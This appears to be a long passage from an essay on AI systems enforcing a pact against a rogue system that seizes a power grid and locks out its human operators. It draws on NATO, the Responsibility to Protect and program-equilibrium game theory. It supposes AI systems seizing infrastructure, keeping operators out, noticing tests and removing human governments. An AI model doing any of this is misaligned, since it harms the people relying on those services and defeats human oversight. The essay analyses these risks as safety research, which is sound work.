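People also use the data centres that AI systems would attack. After the strikes in March, millions of people in the UAE could not pay for a taxi, order food or check their bank balances (IBTimes UK, *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes*). The damage also affected services that government bodies relied on (The National, *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain disrupting services*, 2026). If hospitals and waterworks ran on B, disabling B could cut off services to more people than B's violation had.

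Fast enforcement may also be hard to control. Maschmeyer argues in the Irregular Warfare Initiative article that cyber attackers tend to lose control as they increase speed or intensity. An attack on B might spread to a cloud provider or software company that B used. He also warns that stronger defences could tempt attackers to put everything into one massive attack before defenders learn their methods. An enforcer that expected B to adapt would have the same incentive.

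A rough calculation shows why small violations can justify only small responses. Suppose the eleven-minute lockout did people 1 unit of harm. A fight that stayed between B and C would do 5 units, with a 2 per cent chance of spreading and doing another 1,000. The expected harm of fighting is 5 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 25. Since the lockout is already over, fighting benefits people only if it deters more than 25 similar violations. If B had shut off the water supply for good, the harm of doing nothing might be in the thousands, and the same fight would be worth the risk.

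Like threats against people, this harm would deter only the members that care about people, so the members that care least could be the most willing to fight. B could discourage members that do care by running its software on the same machines as a hospital's.

### Remedies

With graduated responses, members would first return the grid to its operators, then stop trading with B, and disable B's data centres only if it resisted. Most small disputes would end before anyone attacked. But B would have time to prepare, as Italy did when the League of Nations imposed sanctions slowly. If B believed attackers had the advantage, it might also take the first step as a warning and strike immediately.

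Fixed contributions make buck-passing harder. In their military convention of 1892, quoted by 1914-1918-online, France promised 1.3 million men against Germany and Russia promised 700,000 or 800,000, so that Germany would have to fight on both fronts. Y and Z could likewise promise 22.5 units each to reach the 45 they need against X. They would also have to agree to share the losses, because X could direct all its attacks at Y. A member that commits strength in advance can no longer keep it for its own defence or stay out of a response it thinks is mistaken.

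The same convention shows the risk of combining fixed contributions with a low threshold. If any member of the opposing alliance mobilized, France and Russia had to mobilize all their forces immediately, without consulting each other. Read literally, this seems to have required full mobilization in 1912, when Austria mobilized part of its army. But Russia took only limited precautions, and the crisis passed.

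Bismarck, Germany's chancellor until 1890, insisted that Germany would defend Austria only against an unprovoked Russian attack, and only if Austria had cleared its own actions with Berlin beforehand. An AI pact could similarly refuse to help a member that attacked a suspected violator without permission, so C could not start a war over eleven minutes and expect A and D to join. Requiring permission would cause delay, and whoever gives it could also refuse for selfish reasons.

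A high threshold also makes it easier to evade the pact with, for example, repeated nine-minute lockouts. Members could count these together, so that ten in a month triggered the same response as one long lockout. This would require reliable shared records, and a system near the limit might face a severe response to a minor final offence.

People could reduce the harm from any of these responses by running hospitals, waterworks and payment systems on computers that no member of the pact uses. This would be expensive, and those services would have to do without the most capable AI. But members could then act against B without cutting off services to the people they were supposed to protect, so B could no longer use those people as a shield.

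## Making the promise credible: NATO's Article 5

If each member of a pact can choose how to respond, an eleven-minute lockout is less likely to start a war, but a violator may doubt that anyone will respond at all. NATO has faced this problem since twelve countries founded it in 1949. Although it is a defence alliance and not a collective security pact, its members have spent decades trying to make a vague promise of help believable.

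### What the allies promised

Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, an armed attack on one member in Europe or North America "shall be considered an attack against them all". Each of the others must assist the victim by taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". According to NATO's *Collective defence and Article 5*, the Europeans wanted the United States to send its forces automatically, but the Americans would not promise that.

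The American government needed the Senate's approval, so in February 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson discussed a draft with Senators Tom Connally and Arthur Vandenberg. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1949) records Connally's warning that the Senate would object to any hint of an automatic declaration of war, much as Lansing had objected to Wilson's draft of the Covenant thirty years earlier. Vandenberg disliked the phrase "as may be necessary" because it left open who would decide what was necessary. The final wording, "as it deems necessary", lets each ally decide for itself.

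Even this worried some senators. CEPA's *Willfully Vague* reports that Forrest Donnell asked whether sending ten gallons of coal oil would satisfy the treaty if Russia invaded Norway. He thought it would not, and feared that the treaty would pull the United States into European wars whatever its wording.

Strong wording is clearly not enough, however, since the League's Article 16 promised more on paper and did not save Abyssinia.

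Allies also owe help only if the victim requests it or consents to it. This condition would be dangerous in an AI pact, because B could cut off people's communications before they asked for help, or persuade their government to refuse it.

### September 2001

The allies have invoked Article 5 once, on the day after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Edgar Buckley (2006), a NATO official who helped draft the statement invoking it, recalls a colleague asking whether an aircraft counted as a weapon. Buckley's team decided that it did, and that the scale of the attacks and the fact that they were directed from abroad would distinguish them from ordinary terrorism.

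Almost every delegation was ready to approve the draft at once. Even after an attack that had killed thousands of people, a few first wanted confirmation that each ally would judge for itself what was necessary, and that NATO would not take joint military action without a further decision. NATO's legal adviser confirmed both points, and the allies agreed unanimously.

The allies' help varied. NATO sent seven radar aircraft, with crew from 13 countries, to patrol American skies until May 2002. Britain joined the American campaign in Afghanistan on 7 October, and the German parliament approved 3,900 troops in November. CEPA reports that the Spanish government never obtained parliamentary approval to send forces. Buckley says the allies did everything the United States asked, but it did not ask for much. Two weeks after the allies invoked Article 5, the American deputy defence secretary told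 them that the mission would determine the coalition.

This was an easy test, because the victim was the strongest member and could have fought without the others. The drafters were thinking of a Soviet attack on a weaker ally, which would have put every country that helped at risk of nuclear war. People among AI systems would be in the weaker ally's position.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

An ally that is free to decide how to respond to an attack can make its promise more believable by giving up some of that freedom in advance. In 1966 the economist Thomas Schelling asked what 7,000 American soldiers in West Berlin could do against the Soviet army. "Bluntly, they can die," he answered, and after that the United States could not easily stay out. A force like this, too small to stop an attack but likely to draw its government into the fight, is called a tripwire.

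The political scientist James Fearon distinguished between *tying hands* and *sinking costs*. A government ties its hands by arranging to lose something if it breaks its promise, for example by making the promise so publicly that voters would punish it for backing down. It sinks costs by spending money it can't get back, for example to move an army.

Let *b* and *c* again be what C gains and loses by stopping B. If it would also lose *t* by breaking its promise, it will fight when

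*b* + *t* > *c*.

If *b* is 4 and *c* is 12, C will fight only if it would lose more than 8 by breaking its promise. A sunk cost does not affect this condition, because C has already incurred it by the time B attacks. It can only influence what B believes about C.

Sunk costs are also a wasteful way to convince anyone. A system that valued the grid at 11 would not give up 12 to fight for it, but it would give up 10 for a display that was sure to scare B off. A display rules out every such bluff only if it uses up as much as the fight would. C loses nothing by tying its hands as long as it keeps its word, though it may then have to fight when fighting has become a mistake.

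### Small tripwires and large garrisons

Soldiers' deaths may put less pressure on a government to fight than Schelling thought. *The Truth About Tripwires* (Reiter and Poast, 2021) points out that the United States eventually withdrew from Beirut and Mogadishu after losing peacekeepers there in 1983 and 1993, and that the public did not object. In October 1941, attacks on two American destroyers killed 126 people, yet Roosevelt ordered no retaliation. Survey experiments give mixed results. In one, Americans disapproved more of a president who backed down from a threat when they read that 20 Americans had died. In others, which asked directly about troops stationed abroad, the effect was small, limited to certain situations or absent.

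An attacker may also hope to win before help arrives, even if it expects the defender's government to want revenge. Reiter and Poast's best evidence is from Korea. In March 1949 the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin first asked how many American troops were there. Kim said up to 20,000, alongside a South Korean army of about 60,000, and Stalin declined. By September North Korea estimated that between 500 and 2,400 American troops remained. Stalin approved the invasion the following April, after Kim assured him it would be over within days.

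The United States did intervene, which is what a tripwire is supposed to ensure, but the prospect of intervention had not prevented the attack. Some historians blame a January 1950 speech in which Acheson seemed to leave South Korea outside the area America would defend. Reiter and Poast reply that Soviet and Chinese officials privately dismissed the speech as a smokescreen, and that Stalin still worried about American intervention afterwards. They don't claim that the troop withdrawal alone caused the war.

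They also doubt Schelling's own example. Soviet and East German records show no plan to invade West Berlin, so the garrison may have had nothing to deter. *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, argues that small forces can deter because nationalism compels a government to honour its commitment once its soldiers are in danger. The location of troops seems to matter too. Gartzke and Kagotani's *Being There* (2017) finds that since the Second World War, deterrence has worked better for American allies with a larger share of American forces on their own territory, and worse for those with a larger share nearby.

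A simple calculation shows how speed and credibility are connected. Let *p* be the chance that the other systems respond if B seizes the power grid. B gains *G* if they don't and loses *L* if they do, so it is deterred when

*p* > *G*/(*G* + *L*).

If *G* is 10 and *L* is 40, a 20 per cent chance of a response is enough to deter B. But suppose B can take the grid so quickly, and grow so much stronger from it, that it would lose only 10 from a response. The others would then have to convince B that they were more than 50 per cent likely to act. Forces that can slow B down keep *L* high, so the promise can deter B even if B is less sure the others will act.

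### How often allies keep their word

Early studies found that allies joined each other's wars only about a quarter of the time. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, checked what each treaty had promised. Many covered only a particular enemy or region, and some did not require anyone to fight. Among the promises that applied, they found that allies had kept 74.5 per cent up to the Second World War.

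When Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018) extended the data to 2003, the rate at which allies kept their promises fell to 50 per cent for all alliances and 41 per cent for defence pacts. According to Storm's *Measuring alliance reliability* (2023), allies kept 36 of the 59 defence promises that came due before 1945 (61 per cent), but only 6 of the 43 that came due later (14 per cent), and the United States kept none of its own.

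Storm thinks the method makes allies look worse than they are. An ally counts as faithful only if it joins the war, which means sending at least 1,000 troops or losing 100 in battle. Weapons, bases and warnings that help end a crisis don't count. The data also leave out attacks by groups such as al-Qaeda, so NATO's response in 2001 isn't included. Many treaties since 1945 don't clearly promise to fight. Almost all of America's two-country defence treaties require each side only to "act to meet the common danger" under its own constitution.

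The American record rests on five cases. Two come from the 1969 war between El Salvador and Honduras, both of which the United States had promised to defend. It could not have fought for either without fighting against an ally.

A newer estimate is more favourable. In *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) conclude that over two centuries, when war invoked an alliance, allies honoured it about two-thirds of the time. They still find that allies were less reliable after 1945, especially in alliances of several countries, but a few closely related cases account for the low figure for those alliances.

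All these studies share a selection problem, since aggressors prefer victims whose allies look unreliable. Suppose 80 of 100 alliances would keep their promises and 20 would not. If aggressors test 4 of the reliable alliances and 10 of the others, allies will keep their word in 29 per cent of the tests, even though 80 per cent of all the alliances are reliable. Storm calculates that only 19 per cent of the defence alliances active between 1945 and 2003 were tested, compared with 53 per cent in the earlier period.

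But an untested alliance may be unreliable. Nieman and Gibler argue that democracies seem like faithful allies mainly because they tend to be in peaceful regions, where nobody calls on them to help. An AI pact that had never faced a violation would be equally hard to judge.

Developers could partly solve this problem by testing the members. Nobody can stage repeated invasions of Estonia to see how NATO's members respond, but a developer could put copies of C through a thousand simulated seizures of a power grid and count how often it helped. The results would be less useful if C recognized the tests. One of the agents in Google DeepMind's experiment suspected that it was being tested.

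### Doubts about NATO in 2026

NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration* of 8 July 2026 reaffirmed the allies' "ironclad commitment" to Article 5. CSIS's *The NATO Ankara Summit* notes that allies and adversaries both watch this wording for signs of weakening resolve. They also watch the American president, Donald Trump, who afterwards dodged a direct question about whether the United States would be there if allies were attacked, according to ICDS's *NATO After Ankara* (2026).

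Trump was no clearer about defending NATO at the end of the year. On 25 November he met NATO's secretary general, and NATO's *Joint statement* (2026) called the meeting "outstanding". A week later the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reported that Trump had not guaranteed that he would defend NATO and had said the alliance knew what it had to do (*Трамп не стал давать гарантий защиты НАТО*, 2026).

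At Ankara, Trump also repeated that the United States should control Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, another NATO member (DCU's *Don't Look Back in Ankara*). Allies can hardly rely on Article 5 against their own strongest member, because the forces they would need are mostly American. YAC News, a small outlet, reported that by September the United States had settled for an agreement on military access that it largely had already. The outlet's *Pentagon weighs withdrawing up to 40,000 US troops from Europe* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was considering the largest reduction of US forces in Europe since the 1990s.

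The reduction now looks much smaller. In July, the Pentagon began reviewing its forces in Europe to make Europeans primarily responsible for their own conventional defence (Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Begins Review of Force Presence in Europe* (2026)). In mid-November, The Straits Times' *Pentagon eyes smaller troop cuts across Europe in reversal* (2026) reported that about 5,000 of roughly 80,000 troops were likely to leave, partly because Washington was pleased with the allies' higher defence spending.

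About 75,000 troops would be far more than a tripwire, but their usefulness depends on where they are stationed. In a 2016 war game that Reiter and Poast cite, Russian forces reached the outskirts of the Estonian and Latvian capitals in about 60 hours. NATO has strengthened its eastern forces since then, particularly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

The allies no longer rely on the promise alone. ICDS reports that the European members and Canada spent over $570 billion on defence in 2025, 19 per cent more than in 2024. Allies already had doubts before Trump returned to office. IGCC's *Why Democracies Aren’t More Reliable Alliance Partners* points out that Poland raised its military budget by 60 per cent even though Joe Biden had pledged to defend "every inch" of NATO territory.

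Article 5 still has value despite these doubts. An attacker that stands to lose far more than it can gain has to be almost certain that nobody will respond, and Trump's refusal to promise help doesn't give it that certainty. But the threat to Greenland is more troubling for an AI pact, because its members would be promising to restrain each other.

### What an AI system could put at risk

An AI system has no voters, but it may have customers. As long as its developer depends on their money, customers could threaten to leave if C broke its promise to defend people. But some might prefer C to stay out of the fight so that their services kept running.

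Reputation may be a weaker motive. Henry argues in *Reliability and Alliance Interdependence* that if the United States abandoned one ally, its other alliances would not necessarily suffer. Allies who feared a wider war might be glad. Other AI systems might likewise be relieved if C did not attack B, even though C would be breaking its promise to defend humans.

NATO members also plan and train together, which makes it easier to respond quickly as a group. Several AI systems could jointly run the power grid's defences, much as crews from many countries flew the radar aircraft in 2001. B could not then attack the grid without attacking all of them. But if the defences ran mostly on A's computing power, A could disable them by leaving. European allies have a similar worry about relying on American refuelling and surveillance aircraft.

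An equivalent of the soldiers in Berlin is harder to find. A copy of C would not work, because C can start another copy and loses almost nothing when one stops. C would have to risk something it can't duplicate, such as its chips.

Suppose C moves 3 of its 12 units of strength to data centres that share a power supply with the region's hospitals. If B cuts off the power, C loses the use of those 3 units until someone restores it. If a unit of strength is worth 1 to C, stopping B is now worth 7 instead of 4. That is still less than the 12 C would lose by fighting alone, so C would have to move more than 8 units to make its promise credible. If D and E shared the fight equally with C, each system would lose only 4, and even a small stake would be enough.

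The stake works only if C can recover it by fighting. If B destroyed the chips, C couldn't get them back by fighting, and it might not want revenge. B could also keep C's data centres running while cutting off everyone else. To prevent this, C could use chips that stop working unless the grid's human operators reauthorize them every day. If B locked out the operators, C's chips would then stop working too, unless B forced the operators to keep reauthorizing them. But this would give people power over C, and C would probably agree to it only while it still needed something from them.

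Reiter and Poast's evidence suggests that the 3 units would be better used to defend the grid's controls. The units might not defeat B, but they could delay it until A, or D and E, arrived. They would also protect people even if C was unwilling to fight a larger war for them. But a system strong enough to keep B out of the control room might also be able to keep the operators out.

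## Protecting people who cannot defend themselves: the Responsibility to Protect

In 2001 the United States received help from allies it had been committed to defending for half a century. Members of a mutual pact can always hope for such help in return for their promises. People could not offer an AI system anything similar, because they could not come to its rescue.

Suppose two members each have a chance *q* of needing help in any period. Giving help costs *c*, and receiving it is worth *h*. If a member that refuses once can never expect help again, it should help when

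*q*(*h* − *c*) × *δ*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *c*,

where *δ* measures patience, as before. With *q* = 0.1, *h* = 10, *c* = 2 and *δ* = 0.9, the left side is 7.2, so helping is easily worthwhile. If the other party can never help, *h* is 0 and the left side falls to −1.8. More patience makes this worse, because a patient member also thinks about all the later rescues it will have to pay for.

Governments have nevertheless promised to protect foreigners who could not repay them. The most ambitious of these promises is the Responsibility to Protect, in which world leaders committed in 2005 to help populations facing mass atrocities anywhere.

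### From the 2001 report to the 2005 promise

In 1994 some permanent members of the UN Security Council knew that officials connected to Rwanda's government were planning genocide, and the Council did not stop it. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia without the Council's approval over its treatment of Kosovo's Albanians. Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, asked governments to agree on when they should intervene, and Canada set up a twelve-member commission to propose an answer.

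In *The Responsibility to Protect* (2001), the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty argued that sovereignty obliges a state to protect its own people. If the state can't or won't, the duty passes to other states. They may use military force only against large-scale killing or ethnic cleansing that is under way or imminent. A coup or the jailing of political opponents would not be enough. The main purpose must be to stop the suffering, milder measures must have no reasonable chance of working, and the force must be the minimum necessary and likely to do more good than harm.

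The Commission wanted the Security Council to authorize any intervention. It also asked the five permanent members not to veto one unless their own vital interests were involved. If the Council still failed to act, the General Assembly or a regional organization could take up the case.

World leaders accepted only part of this. In paragraph 138 of the UN General Assembly's *2005 World Summit Outcome A/60/L.1* (2005), each state accepts responsibility for protecting its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. Paragraph 139 gives other states a responsibility to help by peaceful means. If those prove inadequate and national authorities "manifestly fail", states are "prepared to take collective action" through the Security Council "on a case-by-case basis". The two paragraphs do not limit the veto, set conditions for using force or offer an alternative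 to the Council.

The UN Secretary-General's 2009 report, *Implementing the responsibility to protect*, sorted these commitments into three pillars: each state's duty to protect its own people, international help in meeting that duty, and a timely and decisive response when a state fails to meet it.

The third pillar is weak, because governments declared only that they were *prepared* to act and did not promise to. Article 16 of the League Covenant required immediate sanctions, and NATO's Article 5 requires each ally to do something. The 2005 text, by contrast, is a political commitment with no automatic duty to use force and no penalty for staying out. If the nine other AI systems had signed paragraph 139, they could discuss B's seizure of the power grid, decide to do nothing and still have kept their word.

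### Libya in 2011

In February 2011 Libyans rose up against Muammar Gaddafi, whose forces attacked them. The Security Council responded on 26 February with Resolution 1970, which imposed an arms embargo, froze assets and referred the situation to the International Criminal Court. Gaddafi's troops kept advancing towards Benghazi, the rebels' main city. VOA reported that on 17 March Gaddafi said he would have "no mercy" on the rebels.

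That evening the Council adopted Resolution 1973 by ten votes to none, with Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstaining. The resolution banned flights over Libya and authorized states to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, but ruled out any foreign occupation force. According to the UN meeting record, *Security Council Approves ‘No-Fly Zone’ over Libya* (2011), Russia complained that nobody had explained who would enforce the resolution or where the limits were. India thought the Council had too little information. Germany feared a long war, and Brazil feared that force would harm the civilians it was supposed to protect. China had serious doubts, but did not use its veto because the Arab League and the African Union had asked for action.

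Governments disagreed about the resolution's aim before the bombing began. Supporters said that its only purpose was to protect civilians, but the French foreign minister, Alain Juppé, also spoke of ensuring that democracy prevailed. Germany's ambassador, who abstained, thought the Council was telling Gaddafi to give up power immediately.

American, British and French forces began their attacks on 19 March and stopped the advance on Benghazi. NATO took command at the end of the month. In April the three countries' leaders wrote in a joint article that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force, but that they could not imagine a future for Libya with him in power. With NATO's air support, rebels took the capital in August and killed Gaddafi in October.

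The intervening states could have widened their aim in good faith. The Commission had said in 2001 that overthrowing a government was not a legitimate objective in itself, but that outsiders might have to disable its capacity to harm its people. As long as Gaddafi had an army, someone could argue that another air strike would make civilians safer. Critics reply that the intervening states could have pressed for a ceasefire once Benghazi was out of danger.

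A British parliamentary committee concluded in 2016 that the limited intervention in Libya had turned into an "opportunist policy of regime change", as Forces News' *MPs Slam 'Opportunist' Cameron Over Libya Bombing Campaign* reports. The committee blamed Libya's political and economic collapse, further fighting and the rise of Islamic State in North Africa on the lack of a plan for the aftermath. It also found that the British government had overstated the threat to civilians, according to The Conversation's *David Cameron escapes parliament just as a committee blames him*. But the committee was judging with five years of hindsight, while Juppé had told the Council that it might have only hours to act.

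Haste is easier to justify for a limited response, such as returning the grid to its operators, than for shutting B down. The Security Council approved a response that the evidence may have been good enough to support, but the response then grew into one that needed better evidence. An AI pact could guard against this by requiring a new decision before each escalation, so members with permission to reopen the control room would need separate permission to destroy B.

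The ban on occupation reassured states that feared a conquest, but it also left no outside force to keep order after the government fell. Similarly, if the other systems disabled B, somebody would have to take over whatever else B had been running. A would probably offer, and people might then depend on A instead.

### Syria, Myanmar and Sudan

Syria's government began killing protesters in the same spring. In October 2011 Russia and China vetoed a resolution condemning the killings, and Russia's ambassador cited what had happened in Libya. The conflict became a war that lasted 13 years and killed hundreds of thousands of people. Syria was Russia's ally and hosted a Russian naval base, so Russia might have used its veto anyway, but it could cite Libya as a respectable reason.

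Myanmar's army seized power in 2021. In July 2026, the country's delegate told the General Assembly that more than 8,000 people had died since the takeover and over 3.7 million had been forced to leave their homes (United Nations' *Responsibility to Protect Begins at Home, Speakers Tell General Assembly*). He was still asking for a binding Security Council resolution.

The clearest failure was in El Fasher, a city in the Darfur region of Sudan. The Sudanese army had been at war with a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), since April 2023. Nathaniel Raymond runs a Yale laboratory that tracks atrocities by satellite. In *Written Testimony* to a British parliamentary committee, Raymond (2026) recounts warning Security Council members in July 2023 that the RSF would probably attack the city and kill people from two ethnic groups, the Fur and the Zaghawa. He recommended sending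 a brigade of UN peacekeepers already stationed in neighbouring South Sudan. He said there were about four months before the roads dried out and the RSF's pickup trucks could use them. He also admitted that the Council was unlikely to agree.

During the RSF's 18-month siege of El Fasher, Raymond's laboratory issued a report roughly every nine days. The city fell in October 2025. The UN human rights office counted at least 6,000 people killed in the first six days, and Raymond thinks the total may be as high as 60,000. Mishra (2026) reports in *Sudan* that UN investigators found "hallmarks of genocide" and concluded that, despite the warnings, "no effective measures were taken by any party".

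The League could claim that it was waiting for the Lytton Report, but the forecast for El Fasher came more than two years before the massacre and identified the attackers, the place and the likely victims. Nobody sent troops, perhaps because Raymond's plan required aircraft, field hospitals and either Sudan's consent or a mandate to act without it. Those requirements don't explain why governments also failed to take easier steps. Human Rights Watch's *UN Body Finds Hallmarks of Genocide in Darfur* (2026) called on them to enforce the existing arms embargo and to speak out against the United Arab Emirates' military support for the RSF, which the UAE denies providing.

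That 2005 embargo covers only Darfur. In 2026 the United States proposed extending it to all of Sudan but withdrew the plan for lack of support. Russia and China wanted to keep the sanctions confined to Darfur (Massoud (2026), *UN Security Council extends arms embargo in Sudan's Darfur*). On 8 October the Council instead renewed the old measures until 11 December (Boechat (2026), *UN extends Sudan sanctions to December*). Governments found it easier to agree on documenting the crimes than on stopping the supply of weapons. The same week, the UN Human Rights Council voted by 28 to 10, with nine abstentions, to let its investigators continue for another year (allAfrica (2026), *Sudan*).

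Almost nobody has openly renounced the doctrine. Most of the 50 states that spoke in the July 2026 debate supported it, and 118 states back a French and Mexican proposal that permanent members voluntarily refrain from using the veto in cases of mass atrocity. Global Issues' *Responsibility to Protect* (2025) reports that the Secretary-General, António Guterres, called the doctrine "an unfulfilled promise" in June 2025.

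### Rescuing some people and not others

The most common complaint is that states apply the doctrine selectively. In the 2026 debate, 20 speakers representing 68 states raised concerns about double standards over Gaza and the other occupied Palestinian territories, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Summary of the 2026 UN General Assembly Plenary Meeting* (2026). Cuba objected that the doctrine lacks clear criteria for who decides when it applies, and that this lets strong states use it as a pretext for overthrowing weak governments.

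The International Commission had foreseen part of this. It accepted that military action against any of the five permanent members, or another major power, would probably start a larger war and do more harm than good. It thought this was no reason to refuse help in other cases, and that states could still put other kinds of pressure on a major power.

This reply is good as far as the people who get help are concerned, but it is weaker as an account of deterrence, because a violator can choose its victims. Suppose ten regions have equally useful power grids, and the other AI systems would defend only four of them. B would seize the grid in one of the other six. The four regions would be safer, but the pact would have moved the harm instead of preventing it. People would be better protected if B could not tell in advance which regions the others would defend, though most would probably prefer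 not to depend on chance.

The reply also does not help anyone harmed by the strongest system, A. Like the victims of a permanent member of the UN Security Council, they could hope for trade sanctions at best.

### Whether the promise encourages rebellion

The political scientist Alan Kuperman argues that promising to rescue people can put them in danger. A group that would certainly lose a rebellion on its own might start one if it expects foreign help, and the government may then attack the group's civilians. He applies this argument to Bosnia and Kosovo. The Commission also noted the question of whether Kosovo's separatists had manipulated outside powers into intervening.

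The size of this effect depends on what the rebels expect and what they have to lose. Suppose a group gains 20 if its rebellion succeeds and loses 30 if it fails. The group should rebel only if its chance of success is above 30/(20 + 30), or 60 per cent. If it has a 10 per cent chance alone and is certain to win with foreign help, it must be about 56 per cent sure that help will come. After Syria and El Fasher, hardly any group could be that confident. But leaders who can flee abroad might lose only 5 if they fail, so they would need to be only about 11 per cent sure of help, and their followers would suffer most of the consequences.

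Kuperman's argument also can't explain every atrocity. The RSF killed people in El Fasher for being Zaghawa or Fur, whether or not they had taken up arms. The danger he describes is limited because the doctrine is unreliable, so a more reliable pact would increase it.

People could misuse a reliable AI pact in a similar way. A government that wanted to get rid of B could cut off B's electricity, wait for B to seize the grid in response and then demand that A and C destroy B. Kuperman recommends not intervening in ways that help rebels unless the state has retaliated disproportionately. The AI equivalent would be to restore the situation before the quarrel by returning the grid to its operators and reconnecting B's electricity, so that the government would gain nothing by provoking B.

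### Voters, relatives and refugees

If foreign victims can't repay their rescuers, the motive to help has to come from other people. The Commission listed four kinds of argument that move governments: moral, financial, national-interest and partisan. It thought leaders often underestimate how much compassion voters feel once something has caught their attention. Governments also care about people who share their citizens' language or religion, and they worry that a war nearby will send them refugees. Nigeria's delegate voted for action in Libya partly because many of the people who needed help there were Nigerian.

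Voters can influence an AI system only through its developer. Once the system can ignore its developer, how it treats people depends on whatever concern for them its training instilled.

Television pictures of suffering can push governments to act. An AI system would not need pictures to know about the people without water, but it might not care about them.

Refugees might give C a stronger reason to act. If a million people left B's region for one that C supplied, C would have to provide more water and electricity, and making B give back the grid might take fewer resources. But C would have this reason only if it was already committed to supplying whoever arrived. Otherwise it could turn them away, as governments often do.

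An AI system may have users with relatives in B's region, though it has no relatives there itself. People could strengthen such ties by buying services from several systems in every region, so that no seizure would affect only B's customers. As with trade, this works only while the systems benefit from serving people.

Reputation is the motive that depends least on the victims. The Commission thought a country benefits from being seen as a good international citizen because other countries will then help it with its own problems. C might similarly defend people to show other AI systems that it keeps its promises. This again depends on whether those systems think a promise about humans is worth keeping.

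The governments that let El Fasher fall were made up of humans and answered to them. Their citizens could imagine starving in a besieged city, and some had family there. AI systems would lack most of these reasons to help, so the human record is probably too hopeful a guide to what they would do if nobody had successfully trained them to care about people.

In another respect, it may be too pessimistic. Governments hesitate to send soldiers who may die, and they can't easily change how much their voters care about strangers. An AI system could defend a control room without risking lives on its own side, and a developer might be able to build one that cares about distant people as much as nearby ones, regardless of news coverage.

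The Commission also warned that "if everyone is responsible, then no one is actually responsible". Each Security Council member, for example, could leave protecting El Fasher to the others. An AI pact could name one system to respond first in each region and a second to take over if the first did nothing, though the people there would then depend heavily on the two systems assigned to them.

### When the victims' government is the offender

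In Libya, Syria and Myanmar, people needed protection from their own rulers, so other states could not help without overriding a government that claimed the right to run its own affairs. El Fasher was different because the attackers were a paramilitary force, although they had previously been allies of Sudan's army.

An AI pact would usually avoid this difficulty. B does not govern the region it has blacked out, so the other systems could act at the request of the region's government. China's and Cuba's objections to interfering in a state's affairs would have much less force.

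The difficulty would return if the pact promised to protect people from *every* grave harm, since governments cause many of the worst ones. A, C and D could then decide that a human government was manifestly failing its people and remove it. They might sometimes be right. But every government on Earth would be in the position that Cuba complains of, with stronger parties deciding when to intervene, and people could neither overrule those systems nor fight them.

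The pact would be safer if its members could act only against other AI systems. If a government ordered B to cut off water to a rebellious city, B would be the violator, and the others could return the pumps to the city's own operators without trying to change the government. People attacked by a government that used only soldiers would still have to rely on other humans, who have often failed to honour the Responsibility to Protect.

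## Whether AI systems could make enforcement automatic

Governments could let El Fasher fall because each was free to decide, once the danger was clear, whether to help. NATO's members kept the same freedom when they wrote Article 5. A state can't easily give up that freedom, because no parliament can show foreigners how it will vote in ten years. An AI system might be able to, because other systems could inspect the software that controls its conduct before relying on its promise, and its builders might lock that software so that the system couldn't back out later. If B seized the power grid, the others would then respond without having to decide whether to.

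Game theorists studied such promises long before anyone could implement them. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) credits Thomas Schelling, in 1956, with the idea of making one's own action depend on an opponent's action. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz described a version in which players hand their decisions to computer programs that can read one another before deciding.

### Programs that read each other

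Suppose C and D each choose whether to help stop B. Helping costs the helper 1 and is worth 3 to the other system. This gives a Prisoner's Dilemma, with C's payoff first in each pair:

| | D helps | D stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **C helps** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **C stays out** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

As in Salib and Goldstein's game between humans and AI, each side does better with the selfish move, so C and D both stay out and get nothing instead of 2 each.

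Each system could instead submit a program that reads the other system's program and then acts for the system that submitted it. Tennenholtz's program helps if the other program is an exact copy of itself, and otherwise stays out. If both systems submit it, both help. If D submits anything else, C's program stays out and D gets 0 at best, so D has no reason to switch, and neither does C. Tennenholtz called such a stable pair a *program equilibrium*. The two systems don't have to trust each other or expect to meet again.

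The copying rule is too fragile for a real pact. One extra space in D's code would make C's program stay out, and ten developers would be unlikely to write identical software. Andrew Critch and two colleagues (2022) therefore studied a program that searches for a proof, up to a set length, that the other program will help it. It helps if it finds one and otherwise stays out. As long as its rules of proof are sound, nobody can get this program's help without helping in return.

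The outcome is less obvious when two of these programs meet, because each one's choice depends on the other's, which seems circular. A theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955 resolves the problem. It states that, for any statement S, if one can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", then S has a proof. Here, S is the statement that both programs help. If S had a short enough proof, each program would find it and help, so S would be true. Anyone who has read the two programs can prove this, so by Löb's theorem S has a proof. If the length limit is generous enough, both programs find that proof and help.

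Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, had a computer check this theory line by line. They also showed what happens when the cautious program, which stays out unless it can prove that the other will help, meets a trusting one, which helps unless it can prove that the other will stay out. Swapping "help" and "stay out" turns each program into the other, so the two must act in opposite ways. Nobody can exploit the cautious program, so it stays out, and the trusting program helps without getting help in return. A pact should therefore require proof that a member will help instead of presuming it.

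### A version for nine members

*Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* describes a group version of this rule that the nine systems other than B could use. Let E be the statement that all nine join the action against B. Each system joins if it can prove the statement "if E has a proof, then E is true."

Suppose E had a proof. Then the statement "E is true if it has a proof" would have one too, because E would be true whether or not the condition held. All nine programs would find that proof and join, which would make E true. This reasoning therefore proves that E is true if it has a proof. Each program is searching for a proof of that statement, so all nine find one and join.

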